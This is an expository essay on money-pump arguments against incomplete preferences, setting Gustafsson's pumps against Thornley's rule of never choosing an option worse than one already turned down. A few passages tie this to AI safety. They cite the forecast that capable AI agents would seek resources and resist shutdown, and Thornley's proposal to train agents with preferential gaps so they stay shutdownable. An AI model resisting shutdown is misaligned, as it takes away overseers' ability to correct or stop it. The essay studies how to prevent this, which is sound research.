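# Avoiding money pumps with incomplete preferences by remembering rejected options

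## Incomplete preferences and money pumps

Most decision theory assumes that an agent can rank any two options, if only by calling them equal. An agent with incomplete preferences leaves some pairs unranked. The standard objection to such agents is that a trader could lead them, through a series of offers they know about in advance, into paying for something they could have kept for free. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) develops this objection most fully. Elliott Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposes training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that they do not resist being shut down. Thornley answers the objection with a rule that an agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

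### Indifference and the preferential gap

X ≿ Y means that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. The agent can have four attitudes to any pair, depending on whether X ≿ Y holds and whether Y ≿ X holds.

| Attitude | X ≿ Y? | Y ≿ X? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict preference for X (X ≻ Y) | yes | no |
| Strict preference for Y (Y ≻ X) | no | yes |
| Indifference (X ∼ Y) | yes | yes |
| Preferential gap (X ∥ Y) | no | no |

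Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It rules out only the bottom row.

A preferential gap can look like just another name for indifference. In both cases the agent has no favourite, and if it must choose it will just pick something. Gustafsson concedes that if we take an agent that satisfies all the usual requirements and relabel every one of its indifferences as a gap, the new agent is no easier to exploit than the old one. For the distinction to matter, gaps and indifference must lead to different behaviour in at least some cases.

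Indifference differs from a preferential gap in how it responds to a slight change in one of the options. Suppose someone offers an agent two pots of money, each holding ten one-dollar bills, and the agent has no preference between them. Adding a dollar to the first pot makes the agent prefer it, and removing a dollar instead makes the agent prefer the second. This sensitivity to any improvement or worsening, however small, is characteristic of indifference.

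Thornley's example replaces the pots with a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An agent might have no preference between them, and might still have none after someone adds a dollar bill to the egg. If the agent valued the egg and the album equally, the dollar would make it prefer the egg, just as the dollar decided the choice between the pots. It doesn't, so the agent has a preferential gap.

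This will be the running example. A is the egg and B is the album. A minus sign marks a souring, meaning the same thing with one dollar less, and a plus sign marks a sweetening, the same thing with one dollar more. The agent's preferences are:

A+ ≻ A ≻ A−, while A+ ∥ B, A ∥ B and A− ∥ B.

The same holds with the letters swapped, so B− is worse than B but the agent cannot rank it against A. Gustafsson treats this symmetry as a substantive assumption. The idea is that if the agent still cannot compare the two when the egg is made slightly worse, the same should be true when the album is made slightly worse.

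Real gaps have limits, of course. Thornley gives the case of someone who lacks a preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still lacks one when the mint comes with chocolate chips, but who would firmly choose the pistachio if the mint came with raisins. A gap that a big enough change would close is a local one. (The gaps that Thornley wants in AI agents are global, meaning that no change closes them.)

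An ordinary utility function can't represent these preferences, because it gives each option one number and ranks options by those numbers. For the egg and the album it would need u(A) = u(B), u(A+) = u(B) and u(A+) > u(A), and no three numbers satisfy all of these. One way of modelling the agent, which Gustafsson takes from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, uses several complete rankings. On one ranking the album beats both versions of the egg (B ≻ A ≻ A−), and on another both versions of the egg beat the album (A ≻ A− ≻ B). The agent is undecided between the rankings. Both put A above A−, so the agent prefers A to A−, but they place B differently, so the agent has a preferential gap between B and each version of the egg.

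Thornley defines an artificial agent's preferences purely by its behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. An observer cannot tell a gap from indifference by watching the agent choose between only two options, but can do so with a third. If the agent varies between A and B, varies between A+ and B, and always takes A+ over A, its preferences are incomplete.

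### Completeness among the axioms

Completeness is one of the four axioms behind the theorem that bears the names of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem is about lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes (a sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome). The other axioms are:

- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery Z, in the same proportions, leaves the preference in place.
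- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms behaves as if it maximised the expected value of a utility function u. That is, X ≿ Y exactly when Σ p<sub>X</sub>(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ p<sub>Y</sub>(o)·u(o), where p<sub>X</sub>(o) is the probability of outcome o under X. The converse also holds, so an agent with even one preferential gap is not an expected-utility maximiser.

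Completeness has always been the least obvious of the four axioms. The economist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of them, a remark that *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes with approval. In Aumann's example, a person prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea when coffee is very likely, and prefers the lottery when coffee is unlikely. Between these cases, there could be a range of probabilities at which the person ranks neither option above the other, rather than one exact probability at which they are indifferent.

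An agent can satisfy Completeness without storing a finished list of all possible options. Gustafsson compares a preference to a calculator's ability to add. The calculator stores no table of sums, only a method for working out the right one on request. An agent violates Completeness when it compares two options and still has no ranking of them.

### How a money pump works

A money-pump argument supports an axiom by describing a possible situation in which an otherwise rational agent that violates the axiom pays for something it could have kept for free. The agent must know every offer in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you do need not mean there is anything wrong with your preferences.

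The classic money pump exploits cyclic preferences. Gustafsson retells a 1955 story about a candidate for a university job and a corrupt dean. The three posts are P, a full professorship at $5,000; Q, an associate professorship at $5,500; and R, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers P to Q and Q to R because the more prestigious post in each pair pays only a little less, but prefers R to P because R pays much more. The candidate starts with P and pays the dean $20 to swap it for R, another $20 to swap R for Q, and another $20 to swap Q for P. The candidate then has P again but is $60 poorer.

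This money pump only works on someone who never looks ahead. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls this myopic choice, which treats each decision as if it were the only one. An agent that knows the whole sequence can use backward induction. It predicts what it would choose at the last decision point, uses that prediction to choose at the one before, and so on back to the start. At the last offer, the candidate would hold Q and pay to switch to P. Accepting the second offer would therefore mean ending up with P after paying $60, which is worse than stopping at R, so the candidate would refuse it. Accepting the first offer then means getting R for $20. The candidate prefers that to keeping P, and so accepts the offer and stops there.

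In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) repaired the pump by moving the payment to the start. The candidate holds post P and receives at most three offers, which stop once the candidate accepts one. P− is post P with $20 less.

```
node 1 -- accept --> P-   (pay $20 to keep P)
  |
decline
  |
node 2 -- accept --> Q    (swap P for Q)
  |
decline
  |
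node 3 -- accept --> R    (swap P for R)
  |
decline
  |
  P
```

This kind of diagram is called a decision tree. Each node is a point where the agent chooses, each branch is an option available there, and the letters at the ends show what the agent ends up with. A plan specifies what the agent does at every node it would reach by following the plan. This tree has four plans: accept at node 1, accept at node 2, accept at node 3, or decline everything. A candidate who declines everything loses nothing and ends up with P.

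Backward induction instead leads the candidate to pay at node 1. At node 3 it would swap P for R, since R ≻ P. Declining at node 2 therefore means ending up with R, and the candidate prefers Q to R, so it would accept Q at node 2. Declining at node 1 then means ending up with Q. The candidate prefers P to Q by more than $20, so it pays. It ends with P−, although a free plan would have led to P. The loss results from foresight, which saved the candidate from the dean's original scheme.

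Gustafsson's central assumption is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could have kept for free. The money can stand for anything the agent cares about. Gustafsson accepts that no single choice in the tree looks foolish given the candidate's preferences. His argument is against the cycle, which prevents the candidate from following the free plan.

This pump is forcing, because rationality requires each step towards the loss. In a non-forcing pump, every step is rationally permitted but at least one is not required, so the agent may lose or may escape. Preferential gaps tend to produce non-forcing pumps. An agent choosing between A− and B at a final node can take either without going against its preferences, so backward induction has no single prediction to start from, only a list of things the agent might do. Most of the technical dispute is about whether anyone can still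 build a forcing pump against agents with preferential gaps.

Backward induction also depends only on future options, so an offer the candidate has declined plays no part in the reasoning at later nodes. Gustafsson calls the underlying principle Decision-Tree Separability. A rule that requires an agent to remember what it turned down conflicts directly with this principle.

### Are gaps irrational, and will capable agents lack them?

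Two different claims often appear together in this debate. Gustafsson claims that agents rationally ought not to have preferential gaps. The claim that matters in AI safety is the prediction that sufficiently capable AI agents will not have them. The argument for this prediction is that capable agents will avoid strategies that leave them worse off by their own standards, and agents with gaps are liable to follow such strategies, so capable agents will end up as expected-utility maximisers. Many writers on AI risk have concluded that such agents would tend to seek resources and resist shutdown.

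How often agents meet money pumps matters a great deal to the forecast, but not to Gustafsson's claim. Gustafsson holds that if a set of preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation, since whether you are rational shouldn't depend on your luck in the offers you get. But an agent that never meets a pump, or can easily avoid it, has no reason to change its preferences, and a training process has little to correct.

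So a person can accept Gustafsson's conclusion and still expect AI agents to have gaps in their preferences. Thornley takes roughly this view, writing that it "matters little" whether the agents people build are irrational in Gustafsson's sense. The forecast depends on whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, and it plainly can.

AI agents might also lack preferential gaps for reasons that have nothing to do with exploitation and no bearing on whether such gaps are reasonable. Developers often train agents in settings where some policy that always does the same thing in the same state earns as much reward as any other. Thornley points out that a perfectly trained agent in such a setting may choose reliably between every pair of options, which makes its preferences complete on the behavioural definition. Training on human comparisons may have a similar effect. *Why AI Safety Requires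 Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the comparisons used to align AI systems generally make people pick one of two answers, with no way to say that the two are incomparable. A rater with a gap between the answers therefore still produces data that looks like a preference.

### Why so much rests on Completeness

Gustafsson defends the axioms in order, and each argument assumes the axioms already defended. The money pump for Completeness assumes none of the other axioms, the one for Transitivity assumes Completeness, and the one for Independence assumes Completeness and Transitivity. The argument for Continuity assumes the other three axioms, and Gustafsson admits it is only almost a money pump.

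The money pump for Transitivity depends on Completeness. Suppose the candidate ranks P at least as high as Q and Q at least as high as R, but has a gap between P and R. That violates Transitivity. But the candidate is not required to swap P for R at node 3 of the tree above, so the backward induction that ended in a $20 loss cannot start. Gustafsson has no separate pump for this pattern and relies on the argument for Completeness to rule out the gap. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), Gustafsson had argued that the money pump for Transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences.

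Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences comes before Completeness in the book and does not rely on it, so it still applies to the candidate with the three job offers. But if an agent can reasonably keep its preferential gap between the egg and the album, his arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all lose Completeness as a premise.

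## How an agent with incomplete preferences can be made to pay

Gustafsson's money pump for Completeness consists of four offers. It is easiest to understand after some simpler pumps that don't quite work. In all of these pumps, the agent starts with the egg (A), a trader has the album (B) and some money, and the agent knows in advance which offers are coming.

### The Single-Souring Money Pump

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the simplest version in 1997. The trader offers the agent the album in exchange for its egg. If the agent agrees, the trader offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and one dollar. So at node 1 the agent chooses between keeping A and moving to node 2, and at node 2 it chooses between B and A−. An agent that accepts both offers gets its egg back and is a dollar poorer.

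Neither swap looks irrational. The agent has a gap between B and A−, so it could choose either at node 2. Moving on from node 1 might therefore lead to B, which the agent doesn't rank below the egg it would be giving up. An agent that was indifferent between the egg and the album would be in no danger, because A− is a dollar worse than the egg and the agent would always choose the album at node 2.

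The trader can't count on making money, though. If the agent tosses a fair coin whenever it has no preference, it keeps the egg half of the time, stops at the album a quarter of the time, and pays the dollar the remaining quarter. When the agent stops at the album, the trader has exchanged an album for an egg, which the trader may not have wanted to do, and the agent is no worse off by its own standards. The pump is non-forcing, and Gustafsson doesn't consider it a plausible way of exploiting anyone.

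### Where the mistake lies

An agent that pays the dollar has still done something foolish. Gustafsson uses this to argue that moving on from node 1 is always a mistake, in five steps:

1. Giving up A and then choosing A− is an irrational sequence of choices. (Gustafsson calls this the Irrationality of Single Sourings.)
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the sequence is irrational. (This is the Principle of Rational Decomposition.)
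3. Choosing A− at node 2 is not irrational. By then the agent can no longer have the egg for free, and Decision-Tree Separability implies that only the remaining options matter.
4. So if the agent goes on to choose A−, its mistake was moving on from node 1.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent actually does later. (This is the Principle of Future-Choice Independence.) So moving on from node 1 is a mistake even if the agent then takes the album.

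Rabinowicz proposes a counterexample to step 2, based on the agent that is undecided between two complete rankings. Each swap is acceptable on one of the rankings, but the two swaps together are acceptable on neither. Gustafsson answers that this agent chooses myopically. Rabinowicz suggested repairing the example by supposing that the agent wrongly expects to stop at the album. Gustafsson thinks the example still fails, because a requirement that rules out only the whole sequence never gives the agent a reason to stop at any given moment.

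Gustafsson calls the resulting principle Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. It applies when:

- X− is a souring of X, and the agent prefers X to X−;
- the agent does not prefer Y to X−;
- the agent can either take X now or move on to a choice between X− and Y; and
- the agent knows all of this when it chooses.

In these circumstances, rationality requires the agent to take X.

This principle is demanding. Suppose the agent always resolves its gaps by picking the album, and knows this about itself. It is then certain to get the album if it moves on from node 1, so it seems to have nothing to guard against, yet the principle still requires it to keep the egg. Gustafsson replies that the five steps assume nothing about what the agent expects to do later, so they should be no less plausible when the agent is certain. He suspects that people who find this puzzling are really objecting that an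 agent with such a policy would be irrational to depart from it at node 2. That objection conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, so it is a reason to reject step 3.

Gustafsson also defends a more general rule called precautionary backward induction. An option's possible results are everything it could lead to through later choices that are not irrational. Under this rule, it is irrational to choose X over Y if some possible result of X is worse than some possible result of Y, while no possible result of Y is worse than any possible result of X. Moving on at node 1 is therefore irrational, because it could lead to A−, which is worse than A, and the agent prefers neither B nor A− to A.

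Gustafsson considers the argument for this rule slightly less conclusive than the one for Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. The lack of an upside does seem to matter less when the agent can't compare the options. If the agent would take the album at node 2 in 999 cases out of 1,000, moving on amounts to a lottery that almost always gives it the album. An agent with a gap between the egg and the album could easily also have a gap between the egg and this lottery, and then its preferences give it no reason to keep the egg.

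If either principle is right, though, a rational agent keeps its egg and the trader gets nothing.

### The Dual-Souring Money Pump

The economist Peter Hammond published a pump in 1988 that removes this way out. The agent can no longer stop at node 1, and has to go one way or the other:

- If it goes left, it chooses between A− and B.
- If it goes right, it chooses between A and B−.

Whichever way the agent goes, it reaches a node where it can take a soured option without going against its preferences. If it goes left, it might take A−, although it could have had A by going right, and if it goes right, it might take B−, although it could have had B by going left.

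Precaution doesn't help here. Going left could lead to something worse than A, and going right could lead to something worse than B, so precautionary backward induction doesn't rule out either option. Minimal Unidimensional Precaution doesn't apply, because it only covers cases where the agent could take something immediately.

An agent that settles its preferential gaps by tossing a coin will get a worsened option, A− or B−, half of the time. But only A− is worse, by the agent's own ranking, than the egg it started with. If it ends up with B−, it has exchanged the egg for a slightly reduced album, so the trader could again end up with nothing more than a swap.

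Gustafsson looks for a case in which the agent gives the trader a free profit. He does not argue that ending up with B− when B was available is bad enough, because he thinks this standard would also rule out clearly rational preferences in some cases with infinitely many offers.

### A missed gain

An agent can also do badly by refusing to trade. Suppose the trader offers the album for the egg, and will then offer to return the egg with an extra dollar in exchange for the album. The agent can end up with the egg (A), the album (B), or the egg and a dollar (A+). If it keeps the egg at node 1, it gets A when it could have had A+.

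This is the single-sweetening case, and it shows a drawback of one way to avoid the earlier pumps. Suppose an agent swaps only when it strictly prefers what the trader offers. In Chang's pump, it would keep its egg and lose nothing. But it would also keep its egg here, since it doesn't prefer the album to the egg, and so it would never be offered A+.

This agent missed out on a dollar that the trader would have given it, but nobody took any money from it. Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability rules out knowingly ending up with a worse version of what you would have had by refusing every offer. This agent did refuse every offer, so the principle doesn't apply.

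Gustafsson's two forms of precaution give different results in this case. Minimal Unidimensional Precaution doesn't apply, because the option available at node 1 is the worse version of the egg. Precautionary backward induction requires the agent to accept the first swap, because keeping the egg gives it A, which is worse than A+, while neither possible result of swapping is worse than A. After the swap, the agent can take either B or A+ without going against its preferences.

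### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson's own pump exploits an agent *because* it takes precautions. It needs one more souring, A−−, which is the egg with two dollars less. The agent's preferences are:

A ≻ A− ≻ A−− and B ≻ B−, while B ∥ A, B ∥ A−, B ∥ A−− and B− ∥ A.

The trader makes up to four offers, which stop as soon as the agent accepts one:

1. Pay one dollar and keep the egg (A−).
2. Pay two dollars and keep the egg (A−−).
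3. Swap the egg for the album (B).
4. Swap the egg for the album with one dollar less (B−).

An agent that declines all four keeps the egg for free. Backward induction starts from the last offer.

**Node 4.** The agent chooses between A and B−. It has a gap between them, so it might choose either.

At node 3, accepting gives the agent B, while declining leads to node 4, where it might end up with A or B−. Since B− is a souring of B and the agent doesn't prefer A to B−, Minimal Unidimensional Precaution requires it to accept. So the agent can predict that it would take the album if it reached node 3.

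At node 2, accepting gives the agent A−− and declining leaves it with B. It has a preferential gap between the two, so it might choose either.

At node 1, the agent gets A− if it accepts and might end up with A−− or B if it declines. Minimal Unidimensional Precaution requires it to accept, because A−− is a souring of A− and the agent doesn't prefer B to A−−.

So the agent pays a dollar for an egg it could have kept for free. Precautionary backward induction gives the same answers at nodes 3 and 1. Unlike the earlier pumps, this one is forcing, so the trader doesn't need luck.

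The agent pays one dollar at node 1 because it might otherwise pay two dollars at node 2. Similarly, it takes the album at node 3 because it might otherwise turn it down and then accept the same album with a dollar less. If it could rule out both of these sequences of choices, it would have no reason to pay.

An agent that was indifferent between the egg and the album could avoid paying just by consulting its preferences. At node 4 it would choose A over B−, so refusing the album at node 3 would be safe. At node 2 it would turn down A−−, because it prefers both the egg and the album to A−−. It would therefore refuse to pay at node 1 and end up with the egg or the album for free. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, treat complete preferences as a protection against these set-ups in general. They need a separate pump for agents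 that have complete preferences but would rather bet on known odds than on unknown ones.

The agent can lose more than one dollar. If its preferential gaps remain when small amounts of money are added to or taken from the options, Gustafsson can chain many rounds of the pump, each with a slightly smaller payment than the last. The agent's first choice is then between paying a large sum to make the trader go away and facing the whole series.

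One might worry that the reasoning relies too heavily on the agent's trust in itself. Backward induction ordinarily assumes that the agent would choose rationally at every node, including nodes that it could reach only by making a mistake. But an agent that has just made a mistake may have good reason to doubt its next choice. Gustafsson therefore shows that the argument works even if the agent trusts itself only at nodes it could reach without an irrational choice:

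- Suppose the agent could reach node 4 without an irrational choice. Then the reasoning about nodes 3 and 4 applies, and it is irrational to decline the album at node 3. But the agent has to decline the album to reach node 4, so the supposition is false.
- Suppose it could reach node 3 without an irrational choice. It would take the album there, so it might choose either A−− or B at node 2, and it is irrational to decline at node 1. But it has to decline at node 1 to reach node 3, so this is false too.
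- Suppose it could reach node 2 without an irrational choice. Since it can't reach node 3 that way, declining at node 2 must be irrational, and it would pay the two dollars. Declining at node 1 would then just mean paying two dollars instead of one, which is irrational. So this is also false.

The only choice left that isn't irrational is to pay the dollar at node 1.

### What the argument assumes

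Thornley points out in an earlier essay, *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that could be false. Gustafsson lists his assumptions, and his argument for Completeness has ten.

| Assumption | Content |
|---|---|
| Backward induction | The agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least at nodes it could reach without an irrational choice. |
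| Principle of Unexploitability | It is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could have kept for free. |
| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | Every preferential gap survives some souring of at least one of the two options. |
| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | If a gap survives a souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other. |
| Decision-Tree Separability | What it is rational to choose at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. |
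| Irrationality of Single Sourings | Knowingly giving up X and then choosing X− is an irrational sequence. |
| Principle of Rational Decomposition | An irrational sequence contains an irrational choice, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are irrational. |
| Principle of Future-Choice Independence | Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. |
| Principle of Preferential Invulnerability | Preferences that would force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation are irrational in every situation. |
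| Possibility of the pump | An agent could face these four offers. |

Gustafsson needs the Irrationality of Single Sourings, Rational Decomposition and Future-Choice Independence only to derive Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Someone who finds that principle obvious can assume it directly and drop the other three.

Weak Insensitivity to Souring is close to a definition, because Gustafsson counts a "gap" as indifference if the slightest souring would close it. But the pump depends on Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity. Suppose the agent still can't rank the egg against the album after the egg loses a dollar or two, but prefers the egg as soon as the album loses anything. It would then choose A over B− at node 4, so declining at node 2 could lead only to A or B. Precautionary backward induction would therefore prohibit paying the two dollars at node 2 and, for the same reason, one dollar at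 node 1, so the agent would pay nothing.

Some options may also have no soured version. Gustafsson gives the example of an agent that can't compare existing with never having existed. It's hard to say what a slightly worse version of never having existed would be. He sets such cases aside by limiting the argument to outcomes that the agent could face in some decision.

The later defences of incomplete preferences deny Decision-Tree Separability and can keep the other nine assumptions. Thornley's rejected-option rule, for example, prohibits paying two dollars at node 2 because the agent turned down paying one dollar at node 1, even though the one-dollar offer is no longer available. Without Separability, the third of Gustafsson's five steps fails, and Minimal Unidimensional Precaution loses its main support. The agent can still use backward induction, and Thornley's case for the rule relies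 on it. An agent that follows the rule can predict at node 1 that it will not pay the two dollars, so it no longer needs to pay one dollar to protect itself.

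## The rule against options worse than one already rejected

Thornley's rule, proposed in *There are no coherence theorems*, is that an agent that previously turned down X will not choose anything it strictly disprefers to X. An agent that has turned down the egg can't later take the egg with a dollar less. It can still take the album, or the album with a dollar less, because it ranks neither of them below the egg.

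The rule doesn't change the agent's preferences. It is only a tie-breaker among the options those preferences leave open, and it depends on what has already happened. One commenter on the essay argued that an agent with no preference between two goods shouldn't object if a trader swaps them in whichever direction completes a pump. An agent that follows the rule would object to some of those swaps, though it would accept the same swaps after a different history.

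Thornley claims that the rule makes the agent immune to every possible money pump for Completeness and that, under certain assumptions, it never requires the agent to change its preferences or act against them. The first claim would matter little without the second. As another commenter pointed out, even an agent with cyclic preferences could avoid every pump by never trading, or by refusing whichever trade would complete one.

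### Three assumptions

Thornley assumes that:

- the agent's strict preferences are transitive, so that if X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, then X ≻ Z;
- the agent knows in advance what trades it will be offered; and
- the agent can do backward induction.

Gustafsson's pumps also rely on the last two. But foreknowledge is a bigger assumption when the aim is to predict what advanced AI agents will be like. Thornley later wrote in the comments that he had become less convinced it was reasonable for that purpose.

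Transitivity of strict preference doesn't imply Completeness. The agent with the egg and the album satisfies Transitivity, since A+ ≻ A ≻ A− and A+ ≻ A−, and the album can stay unranked against all three. Thornley can't use Gustafsson's money pump argument to defend Transitivity, because that argument has Completeness as a premise.

A commenter tried to defend transitivity with a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers P to Q and Q to R, but has a gap between P and R. It is offered a choice between P and R. If it takes R, it can pay a cent to swap R for Q and another cent to swap Q for P, which leaves it with P but two cents poorer. Thornley replied that an agent with foresight would see this coming and take P at the start. The commenter then noticed that the agent would even pay one cent for P at the start to avoid the later offers, although without those offers it might have taken R. Thornley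 found this odd and was inclined to call it irrational. But he didn't count it as a money pump, because the agent never ends up with something it likes less than another available option, so transitivity remains an assumption.

### Why the rule never conflicts with a strict preference

Thornley's proof uses a small tree. At node 1 the agent can take X or go on to node 2, where it chooses between Y and Z.

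1. The agent knows the tree and can predict what it would do at node 2. If both Y and Z were worse than X, it would see that going on was bound to leave it worse off, and it would take X. So if it goes on, at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X.
2. Now suppose that at node 2 the rule forces the agent to act against a strict preference. Then the rule must exclude one option, say Y, and leave only Z, although the agent prefers Y to Z.
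3. X is the only thing the agent has turned down, so the rule excludes Y only if X ≻ Y.
4. Since X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, transitivity gives X ≻ Z.
5. So both Y and Z are worse than X, which contradicts step 1. The supposition in step 2 is false.

The job candidate with cyclic preferences, an example that is not Thornley's, shows why step 4 matters. At the last node, the candidate has already turned down P− and Q, and must choose between keeping P and swapping it for R. It prefers Q to R, so the rule excludes R and the candidate has to keep P. This is the free plan, which saves the candidate $20. The rule therefore protects agents with cyclic preferences too, but it makes the candidate act against its strict preference for R over P, which agents with transitive preferences don't have to do.

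Thornley says the proof is easy to extend to trees with more than three outcomes, but doesn't write out the extension. One way to extend it to finite trees without chance events starts by calling an outcome acceptable at a node if the agent can still reach it and has not turned down anything it prefers to that outcome.

Let Y be any acceptable outcome. If the agent prefers some other reachable outcome Z to Y, then Z must also be acceptable, because any rejected option better than Z would, by transitivity, be better than Y too. So we can replace Y with Z and repeat. Transitivity rules out cycles and there are finitely many outcomes, so this process ends at an acceptable outcome W that is not worse than anything the agent can still reach.

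The agent can now head for W. Every option it gives up on the way was reachable at the start, so it prefers none of them to W. W therefore remains acceptable until the agent gets there, and choosing it goes against no preference. At the first node the agent hasn't turned anything down, so every outcome is acceptable and the agent always has one to aim for.

This argument treats the agent as having rejected every option it could once have reached but no longer can. The result would still hold if fewer options counted as rejected, because the rule would then exclude fewer options. But the definition does affect whether the rule stops the pumps.

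### The souring trees

In the Single-Souring Money Pump, the agent can keep the egg (A) at node 1 or go on to choose between the album and A−. If it goes on, it has turned down A, which it prefers to A−, so the rule excludes A− at node 2 and the agent takes the album. Without the rule, an agent that tosses a coin whenever it has no preference pays the dollar a quarter of the time. With the rule, the same agent gets the egg half the time and the album half the time, and it never pays.

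Following the rule doesn't leave the agent worse off by its own standards, because it has a preferential gap between A− and B. Gustafsson acknowledges in a footnote that extra requirements which don't conflict with the agent's preferences might block non-forcing pumps.

The Dual-Souring Money Pump is harder, because the agent never turns down the egg directly. At node 1 it goes left, towards a choice between A− and B, or right, towards a choice between A and B−. If it goes left, it has turned down only a path that can lead to the egg. On a narrow definition it has therefore turned down no outcome, and the rule doesn't exclude A−. Counting "going right" as an option doesn't clearly help. Going right might have ended in B−, which the agent doesn't prefer to A−, so it may not prefer going right to A− either.

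The rule works here only if declining a branch counts as turning down everything the agent could have reached along it:

- An agent that goes left has then turned down A and B−. The rule excludes A−, and the agent takes the album.
- An agent that goes right has turned down A− and B. The rule excludes B−, and the agent takes the egg.

Thornley doesn't define "turned down", but his claim of immunity needs this broad definition. He treats a strategy as dominated if another available strategy would lead to something better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Going left and taking A− is dominated, since the agent could have gone right and taken A. The broad definition also seems fair in trees without chance events, because the agent could have got any of the outcomes that count as turned down through its own choices alone, though it gives the agent more to remember.

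### The Precaution Money Pump

Thornley claims the rule also defeats Gustafsson's forcing pump, since the rule violates Decision-Tree Separability, but he doesn't go through the four offers. The working here covers all four, starting with the last, as backward induction requires.

| Node | Already turned down | Choice | What the rule excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A−, A−−, B | A or B− | B−, because B ≻ B− |
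| 3 | A−, A−− | B, or go on to node 4 | nothing |
| 2 | A− | A−−, or go on to node 3 | A−−, because A− ≻ A−− |
| 1 | nothing | A−, or go on to node 2 | nothing |

At node 4 the agent takes the egg, so declining the album at node 3 now leads only to the egg. Previously, the agent had to accept the album because declining might have left it with the album and a dollar less. Now it can choose either, because it can't rank the egg against the album.

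At node 2 the agent refuses to pay two dollars, so it will end up with A or B. Precautionary backward induction made the agent pay at node 1 before, but now requires it to refuse, because going on might lead to A, which is better than A−, and neither A nor B is worse than A−.

Minimal Unidimensional Precaution is harder to set aside. As Gustafsson formulates it, it depends on what the agent prefers and what the next node offers, not on what the agent would choose there. At node 3 the agent can still take B or move to a choice between B− and A, so the principle still requires it to take B. The principle then requires the agent to pay the dollar at node 1, as before. Someone who finds the principle obvious, without relying on Gustafsson's derivation, will still accept it after learning that the agent follows Thornley's rule, so a defender of the rule has to reject the principle itself.

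### Paying before anything has been rejected

The last row of the table shows a problem with Thornley's claim of immunity. At node 1 the agent hasn't turned anything down, so the rule doesn't stop it from paying the dollar. Precautionary backward induction does stop it. But Thornley's third assumption is only that the agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, and an agent could do this without using precautionary backward induction.

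If the agent knows that it would settle for the album at node 3, it might regard node 1 as a choice between A− and B, which it can't rank. Paying the dollar would then violate neither its preferences nor the rule, but it would leave the agent with A− when it could have kept A by refusing all four offers. When the agent reasons this way, the rule turns a forcing pump into a non-forcing one.

The single-sweetening case has the same problem in a simpler form. The agent can keep A, or swap it for the album and then choose between B and A+. If it keeps A, it gives up the chance of A+ by that same choice. It did not *previously* turn down A+, so the rule excludes nothing. The case also satisfies Thornley's three assumptions: the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows both offers, and it can predict that it might choose either B or A+ at the second node.

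This is awkward because *There are no coherence theorems* uses the same tree to argue against AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's suggestion of swapping only for something strictly preferred. Thornley counts settling for A there as a dominated strategy, but an agent that follows his own rule to the letter can also settle for A.

Gustafsson's stricter standard wouldn't count the agent's choice here as a failure, but a small change to the tree turns the missed gain into a payment. Suppose the agent has the egg, and the trader lets it either pay a dollar to end the conversation, which leaves it with A−, or hear an offer to swap the egg for the album, which leaves it with A or B. This is the single-sweetening tree with a dollar less on each version of the egg. The agent has no preference between A− and B and has turned nothing down, so the rule doesn't stop it from paying to avoid an offer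 it could have refused for free.

With the broad definition of "turned down", the rule guarantees that the agent never ends up with something worse than what it gave up at an earlier node. The agent's ordinary preferences stop it from taking something worse than another option immediately on offer. Neither the rule nor these preferences prevent it from choosing something worse than an outcome further along the branch it is currently declining.

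Precautionary backward induction requires the agent to continue in both trees. Thornley's later Caprice Rule and Dynamic Strong Maximality, from Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, address the problem directly by having the agent also compare an option with what it could still get.

### When the rule excludes everything

Another difficulty arises when the agent is wrong about its future options. Thornley describes a case in reply to a commenter who suggested that complete preferences would protect the agent better because they don't depend on foreknowledge. At node 1, the agent can take A or go on. It expects a choice between A− and A+ at node 2, so it goes on, intending to take A+. But the options at node 2 are A− and A−−.

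Thornley argues that complete preferences wouldn't have helped. An agent that could rank every option would also have gone on and ended up with A− instead of A. He blames the agent's mistaken beliefs, which seems right. But he also says that the agent takes A−, and the literal rule doesn't allow that. The agent has turned down A, and both A− and A−− are worse than A, so the rule excludes both, even though the agent has to choose one of them.

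Thornley's second assumption rules out this case. As the argument for larger trees shows, an agent that knows the whole tree can always choose a path to an acceptable outcome, so it never has to reach a node like this one. An agent in the real world will sometimes reach one, so it needs a fallback.

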